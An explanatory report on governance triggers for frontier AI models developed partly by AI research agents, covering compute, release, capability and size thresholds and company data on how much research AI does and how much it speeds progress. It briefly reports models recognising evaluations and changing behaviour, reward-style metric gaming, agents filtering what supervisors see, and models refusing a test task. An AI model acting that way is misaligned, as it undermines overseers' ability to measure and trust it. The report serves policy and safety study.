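# Governance triggers for AI models built partly by AI research agents

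## What a governance trigger is, and how AI agents now take part in building AI

A governance trigger is a defined condition that creates a duty once it is met. Governments and AI companies use triggers to decide when the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) must report to an authority, run safety tests, ask permission, or stop. The condition might be a certain amount of computation used in training, a public release, or a dangerous ability found in a test. The people who drafted these conditions mostly had in mind human researchers building a product with a launch date.

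Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that AI systems increasingly help to build their own next versions. These systems, called AI research agents, carry out steps of research themselves, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Whether a trigger still covers the cases its drafters intended depends a good deal on which stages of a model's development these agents take part in.

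### How a frontier model gets made

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different way to filter the training text, a change to the network's architecture, or a guess about why the last model fails at some task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into finding and ranking such ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can be used at any of these stages. Models can predict which of two ideas will score higher on a standard test, in some cases better than human experts. But people have kept most of the control over what to work on. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas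 and results to pursue.

Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Running it means spreading the job over many machines and watching for failures. Agents do much of this work, and Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading companies are close to handing all such execution over to them. Agents also generate and filter data for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and supply the reward signal in post-training, the later phase that shapes how the model behaves.

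A large training run ties up many chips and can last three months or more, and mistakes are expensive. Keeping it on course takes rules of thumb and quick interventions, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how well AI helps with that. Humans still decide whether to start the run. Pistillo and colleagues class this decision as "authorization", along with decisions to deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents, and they report that senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential decisions.

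Agents also help with evaluation, in which the company tests what the model can do and how safe it is. They build test environments, and they summarise and filter the findings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how people and agents might divide the work at an early stage of automating alignment research, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Agents would run the experiments. People would judge whether the results hold outside the experimental setting, whether a model has merely learned to do well on the metric, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. The paper adds that the agents' tasks look well defined but contain many small judgement calls, which affect the larger judgements left to people. People do still decide, but saying so is a little misleading, because an agent that discards a run as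 faulty has already decided something about what its supervisors will see.

For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated AI autonomy in eleven kinds of task on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level four, at which agents plan, execute and revise within objectives that humans define. At level five, agents would have to find the research objectives themselves. The design of architectures and learning algorithms was rated level two and never rose above three. These ratings are nine people's opinions of their own workflow, so they are weak evidence about how other teams work. Still, *Atria Dawn* (2026), another model report, describes much the same arrangement, in which humans largely specify the objectives and success criteria and agents plan within them.

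It is less clear how long the arrangement will last. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The models could engineer an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. By contrast, Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and humans' only meaningful role was to set the direction.

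### The feedback loop

Better models can do more research, which can in turn produce better models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, split this loop into two halves. First, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because a company can run many copies of a good agent at once and each new generation works faster and better. Second, that workforce improves the data, algorithms and code used to build the next generation. Chip design has long had a similar loop, since better chips power better tools for designing chips, but the share of the work done by the tool may be new.

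AI progress can accelerate faster through software than through hardware. New chips require factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that advances in software alone could set off runaway progress. In this literature, an "intelligence explosion" is an AI-driven acceleration that achieves years of progress in months or less.

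Several things limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, like the big training run, take time. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a single quantity, *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe whether research can outpace the hardest of these obstacles, diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1 and nothing else limits it.

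While people still do part of the work, their share limits how much agents can speed up the whole process, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents do nine tenths of the work ten times faster and people do the last tenth at the old speed. The whole process then runs about 5.3 times faster, and it could never run more than ten times faster, however much the agents improved. This gives companies a continuing reason to hand over the steps that people still hold, which, as the last part showed, are largely the decisions. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast take-off.

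### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the name recursive self-improvement. In a 2008 passage Lambert quotes, he described recursion as what happens when you give an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms.

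AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" in a strict sense, to mean the full automation of AI research with no need for human intervention. It calls the delegation of research work short of that point "AI R&D automation". OpenAI, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, uses a looser sense, allowing that recursive self-improvement could occur "even while people remain involved".

The difference matters a great deal to anyone writing a rule. A duty based on the strict sense begins only once no people remain in the loop, which is late, and perhaps also when nobody is well placed to notice. A duty based on the loose sense risks covering every company whose engineers use a coding agent. Salvaggio also questions what the "self" is supposed to be. Each automated loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and a signal that works for code may not work for choosing research questions. A rule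 would have to name the particular system and steps, because the label does not identify them.

### Internal deployment

A company can use AI to build better AI without releasing any of it to customers. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Such a system may run with weaker safeguards than the public version and wider permissions, such as the ability to modify the company's code. If it helps produce a better system, the company can use that system as its next automated researcher and repeat the process.

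The law may still cover internal use. Apollo Research reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in many of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include a developer's own use. But Apollo's broader reading of the texts is only one possible interpretation, and a company's lawyers could argue that many of them cover only public or commercial release.

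### The five pieces of a trigger

American banks must file a report on cash transactions above $10,000. This rule has the same five parts as every trigger for AI: an observed quantity (cash), a threshold ($10,000), an observer (the bank), a resulting duty (filing the report), and a party who owes that duty (also the bank).

The quantity a governance trigger measures is nearly always a proxy for what regulators care about. Authorities watch cash to catch money laundering because they can count it. Similarly, a regulator worried about catastrophe may watch the number of operations in a training run. This works as long as the proxy is correlated with the risk, and research agents can weaken that correlation without anyone intending it.

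A threshold can be a fixed number or a comparison, such as progress at twice the rate of some earlier period. Fixed numbers become outdated as methods improve, while comparisons need a baseline that people agree on, which is difficult for something as hard to define as "progress".

When a threshold takes judgement to apply, the choice of judge is part of the rule, and a company that judges itself also faces the consequences of finding that the threshold has been crossed. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to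 redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so.

Duties range from sending a form to halting a project, and their timing can matter as much as how demanding they are. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their responses in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. A duty to report within some months would be of little use in that case. The developer ordinarily owes the duty. An agent cannot pay a fine or hold a licence, so the duty has to fall on a firm or a person, and the drafter has to choose which act triggers it, such as starting a run, putting a model to use or selling it.

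### Four kinds of trigger and what they assume

The common triggers differ mainly in the quantity, and each choice of quantity carries an assumption about how developers behave.

| Kind | Quantity observed | Assumption about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of operations in training | It gets a more capable model mainly by training on a larger scale |
| Release | The date on which outsiders get access | It does little of consequence with a model before that date |
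| Capability | Results on tests of particular abilities | It tests often enough, and well enough, to notice a change in time |
| Company size | Revenue, spending or staff | It needs a big organisation to do frontier research |

These assumptions were reasonable, since larger runs did tend to give better models. But more efficient training lets a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, and post-training can improve the same model repeatedly, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note. Companies now use agents to find such gains.

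The release assumption looks even weaker. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that existing mandatory reporting schemes either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify which indicators a company should report.

A capability trigger comes closest to what regulators care about, but it is difficult to use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that if automation speeds up progress, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. An interval between tests that was once short enough may then be too long. The tests are also less reliable than they were, because models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

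Company size differs from the other triggers because it describes the firm, not the model. Headcount is a poor measure of size once agents do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if agents reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Spending seems likely to remain a better measure, because the computers still cost money.

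### An invented case: Models A and B

No company has reported the following sequence of events. It is an invention, with round numbers, for trying out triggers on.

> *Models A and B*: A large AI company uses agents that run on its Model A to look for better training methods. Over eight weeks, they find several. People at the company chose the goal and approve the large training run that comes next. The company uses the new methods to train Model B, with 6 × 10^25 operations. Model B improves on Model A by as much as earlier models improved in a year. The company uses Model B only internally for ten weeks, then releases it.

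This is one cycle of recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, provided that Model B goes on to do research. It doesn't meet the strict definition because people chose the goal and approved the run. The training compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are thresholds in European and Californian law respectively.

The measured speed of progress depends on which period is counted. Making a year's gain in the eight weeks of searching alone is 6.5 times the old pace. The case does not include the length of the training run. If it took thirteen weeks, the company needed 21 weeks in all, or about 2.5 times the old pace. Outsiders would have to wait another ten weeks to see any result. If the search began on the day that Model A went on sale, they would observe a year's gain in 31 weeks, or about 1.7 times the old pace.

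The ten weeks of internal use are also longer than the eight weeks the agents needed for their search. The company could therefore use Model B for the same task and finish a second search, with better agents, before anyone outside the company had used Model B.

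## What share of AI research is done by AI agents

Three leading AI companies published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic counted lines of code and research tasks. OpenAI counted the hours its agents ran and the experiments its researchers started, and Google DeepMind counted the code changes that still needed a person. Other researchers have tested AI's research skill by giving models and human experts the same problems.

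### Anthropic's code and its automation index

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% covers production code that the company can trace to Claude. Company leaders' earlier public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from ordinary code generators, not from people.

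In its securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% for September, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean ten points of progress since May, because the wider count had already reached 90%.

Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic also introduced an index of how much of AI research as a whole Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that broke AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person and an AI collaborate. At level 4, the AI leads, doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no person.

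IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the work in each category and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none reached level 5.

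By these numbers, at least 64% of the work is exactly at level 3, one step below AI-led, so the headline share depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between collaborating and leading. A slightly more generous judge could double it. The same caution applies to the rise since February, because many tasks may have improved a little and crossed the line at about the same time.

The company also uses its own model to judge work done by its own models. To check the result, outsiders would need a shared method across companies and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. The sample is likely biased too, because written records capture coding tasks well but probably capture less of the conversation in which a team decides what to work on.

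### OpenAI's research intern and Google DeepMind's code changes

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached that goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can complete "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction a person may give. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

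Much of the published evidence concerns usage. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, that researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

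OpenAI also compared its agents' total running time with the total working time of its research staff. The agents' total was lower until June 2026, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures running time, not results, although it may sound like three extra researchers for each one employed, as Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours each per workday reaches the same ratio, even if most of what the agents produce is discarded.

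Agents' success rate on the tasks researchers give them is a more informative measure. Success rates, as scored by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This fits the definition of an intern, which allows for direction, but gives less support to the claim about tasks that take days.

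Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

### Lines, tasks and decisions

| Company | Figure | What the company counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude | May 2026 |
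| Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research work that a Claude model rated as AI-led | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time against staff working time | Mid-August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% | Code changes that needed a person | Reported October 2026 |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic may classify the same way of working differently. If an engineer at either company gives an agent a high-level goal and then supervises, the task would count as AI-led on Anthropic's scale, but Google DeepMind might well say that a person steered it. So although Anthropic's 26% is about twice the 12% left after subtracting Google DeepMind's 88% from 100%, this doesn't show that Anthropic has automated twice as much.

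The companies also differ in whose work they count. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The term "automation" can also be broad. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research. On that definition, Anthropic's share would probably be closer to 90% than to 26%.

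Even within one company, AI can write most of the code while output rises only modestly. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on one improvement to the training code. Without agents, writing its 1,000 lines takes 8 hours and reviewing them takes 4. The other 28 hours are spent choosing the idea, waiting for runs and arguing about the results. If an agent writes 900 of the lines, the researcher needs 1 hour to write the instructions and the other 100 lines, but review takes 7 hours because nobody on the team wrote most of the code. The job then takes 36 hours, so AI has written 90% of the code and output per hour has risen by 11%. Even if writing the code took no time and review still took 4 hours, the gain would be only 25%.

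The same job can also be divided into ten tasks of equal weight. Suppose the agent leads three of them: writing the code, testing it and launching the run. Suppose also that the researcher makes the three most important decisions: which improvement to try, whether the measured gain is real, and whether to merge the code. AI's share is then 90% of the code, 30% of the tasks and none of those decisions.

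Anthropic's experience looks somewhat like this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, and some of the extra code does jobs that staff would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of research saved would be a mistake, since the company might never have spent that long on them. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that the research overall is going roughly twice as fast as before.

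The share of decisions is the hardest of the three to measure. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction. This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because planning would be a small part of the output even if agents did all of it. A choice between two research directions fits in a sentence, while the code to test either one can run to thousands of lines.

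### Tests of research skill

Usage figures don't measure how good the agents are at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research ability, designing experiments and learning from them, separately from the ability to write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a high-end AI chip) and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next. This repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

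The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pre-training data and making models resist hostile prompts. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited for the study attempted each task under the same limits. Some of the experts had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They used the same coding model but had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

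The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses the chip. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks, so the finding that the model beat the experts is more reliable than the exact figure.

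The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when the same attempts are judged only on the quality of the final result, ignoring chip time, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. A forecaster could use either trend and would reach very different dates.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the larger part of research judgement. Its tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom has. When TasteVal withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts in the baseline had seen their scores, but a drop is what one would expect. The transcripts also show that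 the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

A model classified 540 of the AI agents' final submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. About 92% of them tuned or combined published methods, and the rest modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent much, in which case the test cannot show whether people are better at new ideas.

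In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents do more of the research. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while preserving most of the models' general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The agents did no better when they started from human ideas.

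However, people had already noticed and defined each of these failures, and built public benchmarks to measure them, before any agent began. The study leaves out that earlier work and any failures that nobody has characterised, which may be the more dangerous ones. A model 4.7 times larger than a small one may also still be far from the frontier.

*When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. Humans had again chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and this time the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

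Designing AI evaluations is also part of AI research, and models have done badly at it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Anthropic has also tried to test research decisions directly. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour in a session with Claude, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's step with the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's step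 was already strong, the judging model preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. An agent that made every decision would improve some bad ones and worsen some good ones, and the net effect depends on how often each kind comes up.

### Which figure could start a duty

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these figures to collect, but it would make a poor governance trigger. It is already over 90%, so it could barely change while agents took over the rest of the research. A company near a threshold could also lower the figure by choosing a narrower definition of code. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's figure was either over 80% or at least 90% for much the same work, depending on whether scripts and experimental code counted.

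Agents' running time and the number of experiments have a similar weakness. In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one "experiment", while the human experts usually changed one thing at a time. A company that counted each bundle as one experiment would report fewer experiments for the same research. OpenAI valued spending on agents at its own list prices, so a price cut would immediately lower the figure. The research intern milestone is an even weaker measure, because the company decides what counts as "well-defined".

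The AI-led share comes closest to what a regulator would want to know, because it has room to rise and covers more than code. But a company could lower it without changing the work its agents do. If people briefly signed off on half of the AI-led tasks, and the judge then rated those tasks as collaboration, the share would fall from 26% to 13%. The company could also change the share by redrawing the task categories or rewording the judge's instructions.

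So far companies have had little reason to understate the share of research done by AI agents, because a high figure can impress investors or support a warning about the pace of AI. If a high figure triggered a burdensome duty, a low one would become more attractive. An outside body would therefore have to draw the sample of tasks, keep the categories fixed and re-rate some of the tasks with another company's model. Anthropic has said that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and let them monitor such metrics. A rule could require every developer to do the same.

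A test like TasteVal is harder to influence by relabelling, since an outside group writes the tasks and keeps them secret. But it measures what a model can do, not how much research the company has handed over to it. A regulation that used such a test would also need a rule for refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated those results as missing. That is reasonable in a study, but in a regulation it would let a developer avoid a bad result with a model that refuses the test.

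For Models A and B, the code share could stay at 90% before, during and after the eight-week search, so it would not show the change. An outside group without special access could not test Model B until its release, after ten weeks of internal use. The AI-led share is most likely to show the change, because the agents did most of the search once people had chosen the goal. But an annual measurement could miss those eight weeks, and a company that had someone approve each new training method might persuade a lenient judge that the whole search was a collaboration.

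## How much AI speeds up AI progress

If AI agents lead a quarter of a company's research, its models may be improving much faster than before, or hardly faster at all. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. Acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of capability progress to the rate in an earlier baseline period. AI's contribution is the part of that acceleration that AI caused. A company can have large uplift but little acceleration if its researchers spend the time they save waiting for chips, and it can accelerate without uplift by hiring good researchers.

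### How much faster a researcher works

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card (the technical and safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent in a survey of its staff reported a fourfold gain in output from AI, but the company judged that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling.

Ryan Greenblatt objected, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that outsiders could not tell what "four times" meant. It could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its staff do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. It could also mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is a much weaker claim, because staff may not have taken on many of those tasks without AI. Greenblatt guessed, with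 low confidence, that the stronger kind of uplift was about 1.55 times.

Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work have been unreliable. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, describes a METR experiment in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which is not a problem for Anthropic's staff. Still, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and considered the staff survey it cited very weak evidence, because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

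Kwa instead tried to estimate uplift from output, starting with the eightfold rise in merged code per person that Anthropic reported. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

Kwa's uplift estimate hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of research work. It is 2.75 if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 if it is a good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so coding must have become at least 23 times faster per hour to yield eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent almost all their time on coding, so a speed-up of 4.2 times per hour is enough.

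The estimate is weak because it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a value in the middle of that range, and for smaller gains on the most important code, lowers the estimated uplift to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa estimates about 2.5, but says that others at METR disagree.

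### From faster researchers to better models

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. As Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out, the training run that produces a named model comes at the end of a long process of experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody releases. The computing power that goes into experiments is research compute. Greenblatt combines it with labour in one equation:

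pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means effective labour, so AI that makes every researcher three times faster triples it. Tripling labour alone multiplies the pace by 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If research compute also triples, the pace triples (3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3).

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. A fourfold uplift would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster, but AI progress as a whole only about 1.75 times faster. The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order, and with those values the same uplift would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster.

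People using such models disagree widely about how much uplift would double the overall pace. Greenblatt's figures imply an uplift of about 5.3 times, and Greenblatt thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would imply about 8 times. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 times if Anthropic was referring to the survey's figure. Anyone writing a rule that converts uplift into acceleration would have to choose among these estimates, and nobody has tested any of them well.

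### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models themselves is more direct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

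To measure capability, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A statistical method from educational testing estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

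METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Since then, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Much of the uncertainty arises because the index has no natural unit. If a different assumption made each point near the top of the scale worth a quarter less, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

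METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores are too low, they make the later climb look steeper than it was, which affects the headline figure.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, but the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this condition and says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and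 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### One jump or a steeper line

Mowshowitz observes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. Anthropic's figures from the spring were consistent with that. Its earlier trend rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, about five months of progress at that rate, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the trend.

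METR's data on unreleased models weakens that explanation. With those models included, the later models lie along a steeper line, and the estimate rises from Anthropic's published figure of about 1.7 to 1.9. The curve may still combine a one-time jump with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. That exercise was informal and used very few points, but it suggests that the shape of the curve is still uncertain.

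The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that the trend has steepened but doubts that AI research agents caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had already started to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time when companies began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. nostalgebraist points out that this earlier change came mostly from OpenAI's models, and that the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, when it scaled up the same training technique, with Anthropic doing so later.

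This account fits several of METR's findings. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot to the increase in late 2025, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic beforehand may make the increase look larger than it was. A late catch-up would also help explain why the estimate falls when other developers are included. One way to tell the explanations apart is to watch the companies that adopted reasoning early. If agents are the cause, those companies should speed up a second time as they come to rely on agents as heavily as Anthropic does.

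### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, a subjective judgement that it calls substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but much of the rest of its reasoning is redacted. The people interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. The company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding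 up the research.

In informal polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number with a different argument. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made algorithmic progress two to three times faster, because training compute also contributes. If labour and research compute matter about equally, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so the increase in labour may now have to be around tenfold.

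The match is interesting, but Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence for that. It also assumes that research compute grew no faster than before, which is the assumption critics disputed.

### The case for crediting research compute

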